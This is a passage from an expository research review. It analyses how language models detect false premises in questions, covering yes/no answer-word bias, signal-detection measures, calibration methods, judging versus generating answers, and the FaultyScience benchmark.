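| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62% | 22% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 29% | 47% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 43% | 53% |

Only GPT-4o said "no" more than half the time, and not by much. Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing "no" replies to the disagreement question with neutral replies that chose the second label, but "no" to that question corresponds to the first label. Compared with neutral replies that chose the first label, "no" was less common than expected in all five models. Most of the models rejected the first label more often under both wordings, using "no" for one and "yes" for the other. Some of that change may come from the neutral prompt, which always named the first label first and may have made it more attractive. "Do you disagree"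 is also harder to process than "Is it".

A larger comparison found strong preferences for one answer word, but not always the same one. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences about what is probable, possible or certain. One prompt said that Savir would probably be at the party and asked, "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" Other versions asked "Is it false that …?", which reverses the correct answer, so the researchers could separate bias towards a word from bias against a conclusion. They measured word bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no", with both wordings in each group.

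Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Qwen3-0.6B had a bias of +0.84, close to that of a model that always says "yes", while Gemma-4-E2B had a bias of −0.66, towards "no". Newer and larger models generally had weaker biases, such as +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7, but bias didn't fall steadily with size in any of the four model families. Hasan and colleagues also calculated the lower of each model's two accuracies, which is 0 for a model that always gives one answer and 0.5 for one that guesses. Only nine models scored above 0.5.

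The prompt contained all the information these models needed, so their preferences can't come from not knowing obscure facts. Not knowing a fact may still make a preference stronger.

### A preferred word or a doubtful model

In a detection prompt, the model is asked whether anything is wrong with the question, so a model that favours the word "no" accepts false premises. In a plain truth check, it is asked whether the premise is true, so "no" and "false" both reject the premise. A preference for negative words would therefore make a model miss false premises in detection and reject true ones in a truth check. A sceptical model, which readily calls things false whatever word that takes, would reject true premises in both.

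| Model and test | Usual reply | What the reply does | Preference for negative words? | Scepticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 and PaLM-2, detection in 2024 | "No" | Accepts the premise | Fits | Does not fit |
| Llama-2-70B, detection in 2024 | "Yes" | Rejects the premise | Does not fit | Fits |
| Four small models, nested yes/no step on Syn-(QA)² | "Yes" | Rejects the premise | Does not fit | Fits |
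| The same four models, plain truth check | "False" | Rejects the premise | Fits | Fits |
| Qwen2.5-7B, premise check on CREPE | "No" | Accepts the premise | Fits | Does not fit |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to challenge false premises in free text | No fixed reply | Often rejects the premise | Does not apply | Fits |

The four small models are the most informative because Wang and colleagues gave them both tests on questions from the same dataset. The models said "yes" to almost everything in detection and mostly "false" in the truth check. Scepticism explains both results. The models could instead happen to prefer "yes" to "no" and "false" to "true", but that would be quite a coincidence. A habit of saying "no" when the answer is unknown would have caused the opposite error in detection, making these models accept obscure premises.

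The fifth row comes from *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, which asked models, "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?" Qwen2.5-7B gave "no" an average probability of 0.93 for sound questions from CREPE and 0.84 for false-premise ones. In Wang and colleagues' detection test, however, the same model disputed every sound question from Syn-(QA)². One possible reason for the difference is that CREPE's questions are about everyday things, while those in Syn-(QA)² name obscure people. Another is that Wang and colleagues told the model its job was to help identify false assumptions, which could well make it more likely to report them.

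The bias depends on the prompt as well as the model, so "Qwen is biased towards *no*" would be a poor description. *Represented but misread* (2026) demonstrates this with a different judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% made models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. The criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while *d′* changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction. In the other 24 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share. A detection prompt could similarly mention that only about 13% of questions have a false premise, though this may not help a model that already answers "yes" to everything.

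The last row of the table shows that models can reject too much even when they don't have to choose a label. When Llama-3.1-8B just answered questions from CREPE, it explicitly contested none of the premises, true or false. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* then added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. With this instruction, the model contested 74% of the false premises but also objected to 57% of the sound questions, in one case wrongly stating that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Those rates correspond to a *d′* of about 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so its objections didn't distinguish between them. The instruction mainly made the models more likely to object.

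### Calibrating the labels

If a model favours a word, researchers can measure the preference and subtract it. Hasan and colleagues trace the method to work by Zhao and colleagues in 2021. They give the model the usual prompt but replace the question with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give "yes" and "no" equal probabilities, because there is nothing to judge. Any difference is an estimate of how much the model prefers one word in that prompt. The researchers then correct the answer to each real question:

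Corrected odds of "yes" = odds of "yes" for the question ÷ odds of "yes" for the empty input

Suppose the imaginary model from the first table of ten questions gives "yes" a probability of 0.68 when the question is empty, which is odds of about 2.1. For the sound question about Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the probability of "yes" was 0.60, or odds of 1.5. Dividing these odds by 2.1 gives about 0.7, so the corrected answer is "no", which is right. For the false-premise question about Google, the odds fall from 4 to about 1.9, so the answer is still "yes". The correction has the same effect as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68, and it increases balanced accuracy from 70% to 80%.

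However, moving the cut-off doesn't change AUROC, so calibration can't increase sensitivity. In the CREPE test, the direct premise check had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.67 for four of the five models. If these four models' evidence fits the equal-spread assumption, even the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 60%. For Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing, so no cut-off on its "yes" probability could help much.

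An empty input also contains no premise to judge. It can show that a model is biased towards the word "yes", but probably not that it tends to reject claims about obscure people. Calibrating with empty inputs should therefore help more when a model favours one answer word than when it tends to reject such claims.

A later version of the method estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over a batch of real questions. This estimate would also include scepticism, but using it could overcorrect. If only 13% of the questions have a false premise, a good detector should answer "no" most of the time, and a correction that moves the average towards an even split would create false alarms.

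Labelled examples avoid this problem if their mix resembles the questions the model will get. Dong and colleagues tried this on tests in which a model must decide whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. They shifted the model's criterion by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and used fifty labelled examples from each test to choose the size of the shift. On the tests with fixed answer words, adding a constant to the score of one word worked as well as the vector in 19 of 20 cases. The direction of the shift also matters, since balanced accuracy fell in 12 of 25 cases when they pushed five models towards acting without checking which way each was already biased.

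### Reversing the question

The clearest way to tell whether a model prefers one answer word or is sceptical of questions is to reverse the wording. "Does this question contain a false assumption?" would become "Are all of this question's assumptions true?" A model that favours "no" would miss false premises under the first wording and wrongly flag sound questions under the second. A sceptical model would answer "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second, wrongly flagging sound questions both times.

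Dong and colleagues separated a preference for the word "no" from reluctance to act. They asked models whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake, so "no" advised against the tool in answer to the first question and for it in answer to the second. Reluctance to act shifts the criteria for the two questions in the same direction, while a preference for "no" shifts them in opposite directions, so the average of the criteria measures reluctance and half their difference measures the word preference. Of the 16 models they tested, four mainly had a preference for "no" (GLM-4-32B and three versions of Qwen3.5). The other twelve were still reluctant to act after this correction.

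The same arithmetic would work for premises. Let *c*₁ be the criterion for flagging a question under the original wording and *c*₂ the criterion under the reversed one:

Reluctance to flag = ½(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

Preference for "no" = ½(*c*₁ − *c*₂)

Suppose a model given the original wording flags 40% of the false-premise questions and 10% of the sound ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.03 and a *c* of 0.77. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the reversed wording if sensitivity stays the same.

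| | False-premise questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 40% | 10% | 0.77 |
| Reversed, if the model prefers the word "no" | 90% | 60% | −0.77 |
| Reversed, if the model is reluctant to flag anything | 40% | 10% | 0.77 |

Balanced accuracy is 65% in all three rows, so the test works only if the two kinds of question are reported separately. In practice, sensitivity would probably change a little too. Hasan and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 71% to 58% when "Is it true that …?" became "Is it false that …?" Adding "not" was worse, perhaps because a question such as "Is it not correct that …?" can sound like a request for agreement. On reversed questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79% when the prompt used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 18% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Asking "Are all of this question's assumptions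 true?" avoids negation. If the bias is toward the word "no" itself, this wording should turn the misses into false alarms.

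## Choosing a label compared with writing an answer

Researchers can test a model on almost any fact in two ways. They can ask "What is the capital of France?" and grade the answer, or ask "Is Paris the capital of France?" and check the yes or no. If models were generally worse at judging than at answering, GPT-4's trouble with false premises would be one case of a wider weakness, and nested questions would need no special explanation. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 suggested that models are worse at judging. A 2026 study of how models learn facts found the opposite, so any wider weakness can't simply be that judging is harder.

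### What a one-word verdict leaves out

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, and it can use every token it has already written to work out the next one. If it has to reply "yes" or "no" straight away, it must identify the premise, check it and choose the label before it writes anything. If it can write a full answer instead, it spreads the work over dozens of tokens.

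Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught them to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Even a model that could give everyone's birth month correctly failed to say whether someone was born in an even-numbered month, despite 25,000 training examples of such questions. It succeeded if it wrote down the month first. Training on examples with the month written out didn't help when the model later had to answer without writing the month first.

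GPT-4 and Llama-3 still had this trouble in May 2024 with questions such as whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. But GPT-4 could classify the sum of two small numbers in the prompt as even or odd without writing out the sum. The difficulty seems to lie in using a fact the model has to recall, which checking who founded Google also requires. The comparison is inexact because plenty of text names Google's founders, while hardly any mentions whether a birth month is even, so a model might judge the premise about Google by how familiar it looks.

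A model can also write a good free reply with less knowledge than it needs to detect the false premise. "He founded Facebook, in 2004" is a good answer to the question about Zuckerberg and Google, and a model can write it just by recalling what Zuckerberg founded. To detect the false premise, the model has to conclude that he didn't found Google, which doesn't follow from the Facebook fact alone because one person can found two companies. A grader who accepts implicit corrections may therefore give a model credit for a judgement it never made.

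Finally, a forced label hides how uncertain a model is, because a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 produces the same reply as one that gives it 0.95. In free text, the less certain model could write that it knows of no link between Zuckerberg and Google's founding, and some graders would accept that answer.

These explanations all imply that detection is harder than it looks, but choosing a label has an advantage over writing an answer, because there are only two labels. Hu and Frank treated free production as the more demanding format for that reason.

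### Studies in which producing came out ahead

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models can produce things they don't understand. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation and common-sense questions. Each model wrote responses in one task and picked the right response from a set of candidates in another. Crowd workers graded the written responses and did the picking task themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse than people at picking. Both models did so on seven.

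This is a comparison with people, so it doesn't show that the models picked less accurately than they wrote. In the study's image tests, models were more accurate at choosing pictures than at producing them. Midjourney produced a picture that matched the description for 63% to 85% of prompts, depending on the dataset, while the best picture-matching models chose the right one of two pictures 85% to 88% of the time. People did better still, at 93% to 100%.

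GPT-4's accuracy at picking the correct summary of a news article also depended heavily on the wrong options. It was right every time when the wrong summaries came from other articles, but only 19% of the time when they were about the same article and contained subtle errors. Writing a summary is equally hard in both cases, so a researcher can make judging look easier or harder than writing by changing the wrong options. The deliberately similar names in Syn-(QA)² make judging hard.

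West and colleagues found an exception in their results. When GPT-4 had to write text under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word and "beach" as the seventh, it was often better at checking whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them. They suggest that precise constraints are easy to check but hard to satisfy.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) came closer to the comparison that matters for false premises. Three models answered 905 trivia questions and then judged other models' answers to the same questions, without seeing the correct answers. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the judge had answered correctly, and come from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts.

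| Judge | Own answers correct | Verdicts correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 86% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 91% | 16% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged answers less accurately than they answered questions, while PaLM-2 did slightly better at judging. Much of the shortfall came from judging answers by Vicuna-13B, a weaker model that often went on to write new questions. This messy text may have caused some of the wrong verdicts. High scores on the stronger models' answers can also be misleading. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of GPT-4's answers correctly, but a judge that marked them all correct would have scored about 88%.

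The last two columns are stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 accepted most of the wrong answers to questions they had just answered correctly. Oh and colleagues put the judges' accuracy on these questions at 80–90%, although their counts come to 77–79%. GPT-4 also did not label about 8% of its own right answers as correct. The prompt told the judges to "simply answer" with a label, while the models could answer the trivia questions in any form, so a lack of room to reason could explain part of these errors.

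GPT-4 sometimes recognised answers that it couldn't produce. When it had answered a question wrongly and another model had answered it correctly, GPT-4 accepted the correct answer in 35 of 45 cases (78%), about the same rate as for questions it could answer. PaLM-2 accepted 89% in the same situation, but this is weak evidence that it recognised correct answers, because it accepted nearly everything.

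*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' judgments of answers were consistent with the answers they generated. The paper's example is ChatGPT answering "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then calling "7+8=15" false. A model could get perfect agreement by approving every answer, so in some tasks the researchers asked the model for both a right and a wrong answer, then checked whether it could tell the two apart. In other tasks, the model chose between two options in random order. Chance agreement was 50%.

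GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, compared with 79% for GPT-3.5 and 60% for Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model. Consistency varied widely between tasks, with GPT-4 scoring 95% on trivia and 76% on arithmetic. Trivia is the task closest to checking a premise, so these results only weakly support a general failure of judgement. However, the trivia test let the model compare two options, which may have made it easier.

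Agreement also can't show which reply was wrong. Li and colleagues report separate accuracies only for the Alpaca models. On trivia, Alpaca-30B was right 66% of the time when answering and 65% when judging, but guessing alone would get 50% of the judgments right. The earlier correction for guessing lowers the 65% to about 31%, well below the model's accuracy when answering. On a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation to reach a given total, the model solved 44% but judged solutions with 97% accuracy. It could write out its working both when solving and when judging.

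Some disagreement between the two modes isn't an error. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of noble gases. Asked to name one, a model will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", but it should accept both. For an idealised agent with consistent beliefs, they prove that

odds of judging *y* correct = [*P*(*y* | asked for a right answer) ÷ *P*(*y* | asked for a wrong answer)] × *r*

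The factor *r* allows for the agent favouring *y* more among wrong answers than among right ones, or the reverse. Suppose the agent says "oganesson" 0.1% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.001% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. If *r* is 1, the odds are 100 to 1, and the agent should accept the answer with 99% probability. So the agent can be nearly certain that an answer is right even if it would rarely give that answer itself.

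Other comparisons give mixed results. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models were not reliably better at choosing among their own earlier answers than at producing an answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which used exam questions and maths problems, choosing from a list of options was much easier for models than writing an answer. When they had to call each option true or false on its own, their accuracy fell close to that of writing, and smaller models did worse at these verdicts. Detecting a false premise is more like judging each option on its own, because the model sees one question with nothing to compare it to.

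### Recognising a fact before recalling it

All these studies used facts and skills that the models had picked up from unknown amounts of training text. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) controlled the training. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. At each stage of training they tested recall ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and verification, in which the model had to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

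Every model learned to verify the facts before it could recall them. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while recall was close to zero, so guessing can't explain the difference. The gap usually closed with more training, though in one small model, Phi-4 Mini, it never fully closed. Further training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts made recall collapse, while verification declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models.

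This makes sense if recognising a fact takes a weaker memory than reproducing it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows theoretically that a model can learn to verify correct solutions while being very unlikely to write one. In the accompanying experiment, a small model learned to judge whether a route visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. It was 99% accurate on new problems but produced no correct routes.

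Davidson and colleagues also changed some facts by replacing the answer in every training sentence, then continued training the models. When asked the question, the models soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify an answer, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

That could produce the 2024 pattern for questions based on outdated facts. Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive, and someone asks a question that assumes the old one is still in charge. A model in this state might name the new chief executive in its reply but find nothing false in the question when asked to check it. The explanation doesn't extend to most of Syn-(QA)², though, because most of its false premises were never true, such as the premise that Anne Frank was Goethe's mother.

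Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave the same way, using three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024 that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers. The table shows averages over the three at low reasoning effort. The "corrected" column applies the earlier correction for guessing, 2*a* − 1.

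| Model | Recall | Verification | Verification, corrected | True values accepted | False values rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −22% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% | 78% | 56% |

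Davidson and colleagues report that verification beats recall by 18 to 39 points, but those figures aren't corrected for guessing. After the correction, recall and verification are nearly equal in every model except nano, which scored below chance on verification. Verification still has an advantage for facts with moderate coverage. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, for a corrected verification score of 68%. Part of that lead may come from partial memories, since someone who remembers only which team won can reject some false scores but can't recall the exact one.

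Most of the commercial models also leaned towards acceptance. GPT-5.4 accepted 36% of the false values and rejected only 18% of the true ones. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally accurate on both. The small models that rejected most true premises from Syn-(QA)² leaned the other way. In a further test on the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs, models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. This resembles the acceptance of outdated facts in the controlled experiment.

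Models asked for a verdict can also give one when they have no knowledge to base it on. Several of the models often declined to supply old lottery numbers, but none ever declined to judge whether given numbers were correct. Two replies based their verdicts on guesses about the prompt. One said that the model couldn't look up a draw from August 2002, then accepted the numbers because statements in such prompts are often accurate. The other treated similar numbers as probably made up for a test.

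### Checking an answer and checking a question

The question "Is Paris the capital of France?" states the whole fact to be checked, in nearly the same form the model learned it. With a detection prompt, the model also has to work out which claims to check.

More importantly, recall and verification concern the same fact in the Paris example but different facts in the false-premise tests. A model needs the date to answer "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Facebook?", but it needs to know who founded the company to pass the detection test on the same question. It could know either fact without the other. The Google version has no date to recall, so a good reply corrects the premise. The finding that models learn to verify a fact before they can recall it therefore doesn't predict which test will be easier.

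The experiments with invented facts also tested verification under more favorable conditions. Davidson and colleagues told the models to reason before giving a verdict, and asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of agreeing wouldn't raise the score. Daswani and colleagues asked only one version of the question and had the model give its label before any explanation.

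GPT-4 gave acceptable answers to 89% of the single-hop questions in Syn-(QA)², so it must have recalled many of the facts they depend on. If verification needs less exposure than recall, GPT-4 should also have been able to verify most of those facts. Something about the form of the detection test, or about how acceptable answers were defined, must therefore account for much of the difference between its answering and detection results. For the small models that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested, the facts might be so obscure that the models learned neither to recall nor to verify them.

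### Yes or no compared with a scale

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tests the effect of answer format on five models by keeping the content fixed and changing only the kind of verdict. The models played survey respondents with assigned backgrounds. They gave opinions on 210 statements about values and judged the tone of 213 news headlines, either on a numerical scale or by choosing one of two labels. Neither task involved judging facts. To compare the formats, the researchers counted a rating above the midpoint as favourable.

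| Verdict | Scale | Neutral labels | "Yes" is favourable | "No" is favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the statement | 74.5% | 65.7% or 58.7% | 60.7% | – |
| Calls the headline positive | 39.9% | 24.6% | 23.2% | 59.3% |

The neutral labels were 1 and 0 for the statements, and K and L for the headlines. For the statements, support fell further when its label was 0.

Models gave fewer favourable verdicts with two labels than on a scale, even when the labels were neutral, so a bias against the word "yes" can't be the only cause. The word also mattered, though. When asked whether a headline was negative, the models answered "no" so often that 59.3% of the headlines came out as positive. A different threshold could explain some of the drop in favourable verdicts, since a model might rate something 6 out of 10 but still not give it the favourable label. For the headlines, however, Lu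 and colleagues also had ratings from people. Compared with these, the models' ratings showed no overall bias, but their two-label verdicts were too negative. In detection, the lean towards unfavourable verdicts and the lean towards "no" would have opposite effects.

A scale may also preserve information that a single label loses. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of chatbot replies and checked whether the reply that people preferred got the higher score. The usual method takes the model's most probable score. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each reply separately from 1 to 9, averaging raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 72% to 79%. The two replies had the same most probable score in 35% of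 the pairs, and in those pairs the average favoured the reply people preferred 69% of the time.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studies models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search. It reports that the models agree with people less on graded labels than on yes-or-no labels.

The difference partly comes from the scale itself, because a finer scale offers more ways to disagree. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that every model was over 95% confident on average in its yes-or-no verdicts, including the wrong ones. If a model is that confident when it is wrong, a finer scale can reveal little uncertainty.

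### Reasoning first, and a test of the explanation

Chain-of-thought prompting should help if the main problem is a lack of room to reason, but its record is mixed. It was decisive for the invented biographies, where the model had to write down a fact before judging it. When Li and colleagues added it to the judging prompt, Alpaca-30B's agreement with itself on arithmetic rose from 54% to 63%. But it often made graded scores worse. Wang, Zhang and Choi got better results without it in 30 of 40 comparisons that used averaged scores, apparently because the model committed to one line of argument and its scores no longer reflected its uncertainty. More reasoning effort hardly changed the accuracy of the commercial models on shares, basketball and lotteries, though it made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false values. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*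 (2026) likewise found that effort affected neither the accuracy nor the leniency of models grading responses. When models judged premises, reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash reject more true ones in several conditions, and in the 2024 detection test it came too late to affect the label.

If having to give a one-word verdict holds models back, they should do better on the same nested question when only the required reply changes, from a bare yes or no to a graded or free-text verdict.

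| Required reply to the detection prompt | What it adds to a bare label |
|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 of how likely a false premise is | Room to express doubt |
| A list of the premises, a check of each, then yes or no | Room to reason |
| A short free-text verdict on whether anything is wrong | Both, and freedom from fixed labels |

If the nesting explanation is right, none of these changes should help much, because the model would still have to judge a quoted question. For a fair test, researchers should use AUROC to compare the ratings with the model's probability of "yes", because ratings could otherwise do better just by moving the cut-off. If the probabilities separate the questions as well as the ratings do, they already contained the same information, and reducing them to a label discarded it.

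One result described earlier counts against the prediction. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, when Qwen2.5-7B was told to point out false assumptions in free text, it objected to sound questions as often as to false-premise ones. That prompt didn't contain a nested question, and a model that can't tell true premises from false ones would fail in any format. A better test would use a model that already corrects most of the same false premises when it answers the questions.

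## Studies in which detection came out easier

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn et al.) reports the opposite of the 2024 result. Qwen2.5-72B answered "yes" for 95% of faulty science questions when asked whether something was wrong with them, but objected to 10.8% when just told to answer them. All four models tested showed a gap in this direction, and each gap was larger than GPT-4's 29 points in 2024. Every question in the test was faulty, however, so the scores don't measure how often the models would have flagged sound ones.

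### Faulty science questions

The FaultyScience dataset has more than 15,000 questions. About 100 university students contributed questions with natural errors, and the researchers removed any that weren't about science or were too obviously broken. Two annotators then judged each question independently and agreed that 2,610 were seriously faulty. The 1,000 test questions come from this group, 125 from each of eight fields.

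Few of the faults are false premises in the strict sense. Across the whole dataset, 36% of the questions are inconsistent, 28% make no sense, 25% leave out necessary information, and only 12% contain incorrect information. One question gives a classifier's accuracy (95%), precision (90%) and recall (85%) on balanced data, and asks for its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 put the last two figures into the formula and answered 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it correctly answered that the three figures can't all be true. That precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 88%.

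Each model got three prompts. The first just told it to answer the question. The second added a hint that, if the question had issues, the model should explain what prevented a valid answer. The third asked whether the question had an issue that ruled out a valid answer, yes or no, and why. The table shows the percentage of faulty questions each model recognised.

| Model | Detection | Answer, with a hint | Just answer |
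|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.0 | 40.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.8 | 24.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4 | 88.1 | 48.6 | 34.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.2 | 27.8 | 10.2 |

Every model did better with the hint but still scored at least 39 points below its detection score. The detection prompt also presented the question as something to judge, so nesting the question this way didn't stop the models from saying "yes", though this doesn't show whether they said it for the right questions.

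### Why the models answered anyway

Ahn and colleagues attribute missed false premises to the way models generate text, one token at a time. A model starts answering without first deciding whether to answer or object. It may know enough to spot the false premise, but nothing in the process makes it use that knowledge first.

The researchers read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies in which it had found the fault in a question when asked to detect it but ignored the fault when answering. In about 35% of the pairs, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, some decks held 543 club cards, and Jake took 561 of them and then returned 111. GPT-4 replied that 93 were left. In about 25%, it answered only the part that could be answered. One question stated that quenching is the same as tempering and asked how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained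 enthalpy but did not correct the false statement. In another 12%, it seemed to favor a helpful-looking reply over saying that the question made no sense. More than a quarter of the pairs fit none of these patterns.

These patterns don't show why GPT-4 replied as it did. The metallurgy reply, for example, could come from a reasonable decision to answer the question and ignore a mistake that didn't affect it.

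GPT-4 may also have shown the 2024 pattern on some questions, which can't be seen from the number of pairs alone. Its scores on 1,000 questions correspond to 881 faults found in detection and 349 in answering. If all 646 pairs come from those questions, GPT-4 found only 235 faults in both tests, so it objected to 114 questions when answering but accepted them in detection. This is only a possibility, because Ahn and colleagues don't state which questions the pairs came from.

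Their remedy was to train Qwen to begin each reply with a marker for either diagnosis or answering. With the plain answering prompt, its score rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. But the training questions were all faulty, and each appeared once with each marker, so the training never rewarded the model for distinguishing faulty questions from sound ones. Because answering examples had 0.6 times the weight of diagnosing ones, a model that fitted the training data perfectly would choose diagnosis 62.5% of the time, whatever the question.

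Ahn and colleagues used sound questions, from two standard benchmarks, only to check the retrained models. A model retrained on GPT-4's replies chose the diagnosis marker for 54% of the FaultyScience questions, 32% of a set of questions about causes, and 20% of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It often answered normally after choosing the marker, so it diagnosed a fault in only about 13% of the questions about causes and none of the GPQA questions. These low rates are reassuring, but the benchmarks differ from FaultyScience in style as well as soundness. The original comparison of three prompts included no sound questions, so it has no false-alarm rates.

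### Testing only faulty questions

On FaultyScience, a model that said "yes" to every detection prompt would score 100%, and one that answered every question without objecting would score 0%. Both would score 50% on a balanced set, because neither can tell a faulty question from a sound one. Even a 100-point gap on FaultyScience could therefore come from a change in how readily a model objects, without any change in what it recognises.

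Qwen's actual gap could arise in nearly the same way. Suppose Qwen had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.0 with both prompts, about the same as Llama-3 had when judging plain premises from Syn-(QA)². Its hit rate with each prompt would then determine its false-alarm rate with that prompt.

| Prompt | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged, if *d′* is 1.0 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
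| Detection | 95% | 74% | 61% |
| Just answer | 10.8% | 1% | 55% |

The gap shrinks from 84 points to 6, although the model tells the questions apart equally well in both rows. The published scores are consistent with these false-alarm rates, but Qwen's real rates may be quite different.

In some tests, models flag almost every question, whether or not its premise is false. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, one version of GPT-3, given no examples, flagged 98.5% of the false-premise questions. Its overall accuracy on the balanced test was 53.2%, so it must also have flagged about 92% of the sound questions. On a test with only false-premise questions, it would have scored higher than Qwen's 95%.

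Counting questions with no false premise can reverse the result, as it did for four of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with a yes/no step on Syn-(QA)².

A low answering score needs the same caution. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) gave a small on-device model 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model made up answers to 69.1% of them but wrongly refused only one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%). If the rest of its replies to the false-premise questions count as flags, these rates correspond to a *d′* of about 2.0 and a criterion of about 1.5. The model distinguished the two kinds of question fairly well but rarely objected. The estimate is rough because there was only one wrong refusal, and questions about real things may have been easy to recognise as sound.

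Some detection prompts don't make models flag too many questions. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about pictures, where a premise might misstate the number or position of objects. Their published percentages imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged about 64% of the false-premise questions and 12% of the sound ones, while LLaVA-OneVision flagged about 31% and 7%, respectively. False-alarm rates vary too much to assume that the FaultyScience models flagged either most sound questions or few of them.

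### Visible errors, strict grading and examples

Apart from sound questions, another difference between FaultyScience and the 2024 experiment is that many of FaultyScience's errors are visible in the text. One question has Jake taking 561 cards from a total of 543, and another has gears that weigh −2 kg each, so a model can spot the errors without outside facts about Jake or the gears. By contrast, a model needs facts about Ranbir Kapoor's and Aamir Khan's families to judge whether the two are related, and asking it to look for an error won't supply facts it lacks. A warning can therefore help detection more when the evidence is already in the prompt.

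Grading also made answering harder in FaultyScience. Ahn and colleagues say that a reply to the plain prompt had to state the fault explicitly and give no substantive answer that assumed a corrected premise. A strict grader could fail the reply "Zuckerberg didn't found Google; Page and Brin did, in 1998" because it goes on to answer the corrected question, though it would surely have passed in 2024.

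The rule is even stricter for questions with missing information. One question is how many swimming pools could be filled with the water a giraffe drinks in ten years, at 50 litres a day, with no pool size given. The retrained model's answer was about 0.91 pools, assuming that a pool holds about 200,000 litres. Ahn and colleagues count this as an error, though many people would accept an answer that states its assumption.

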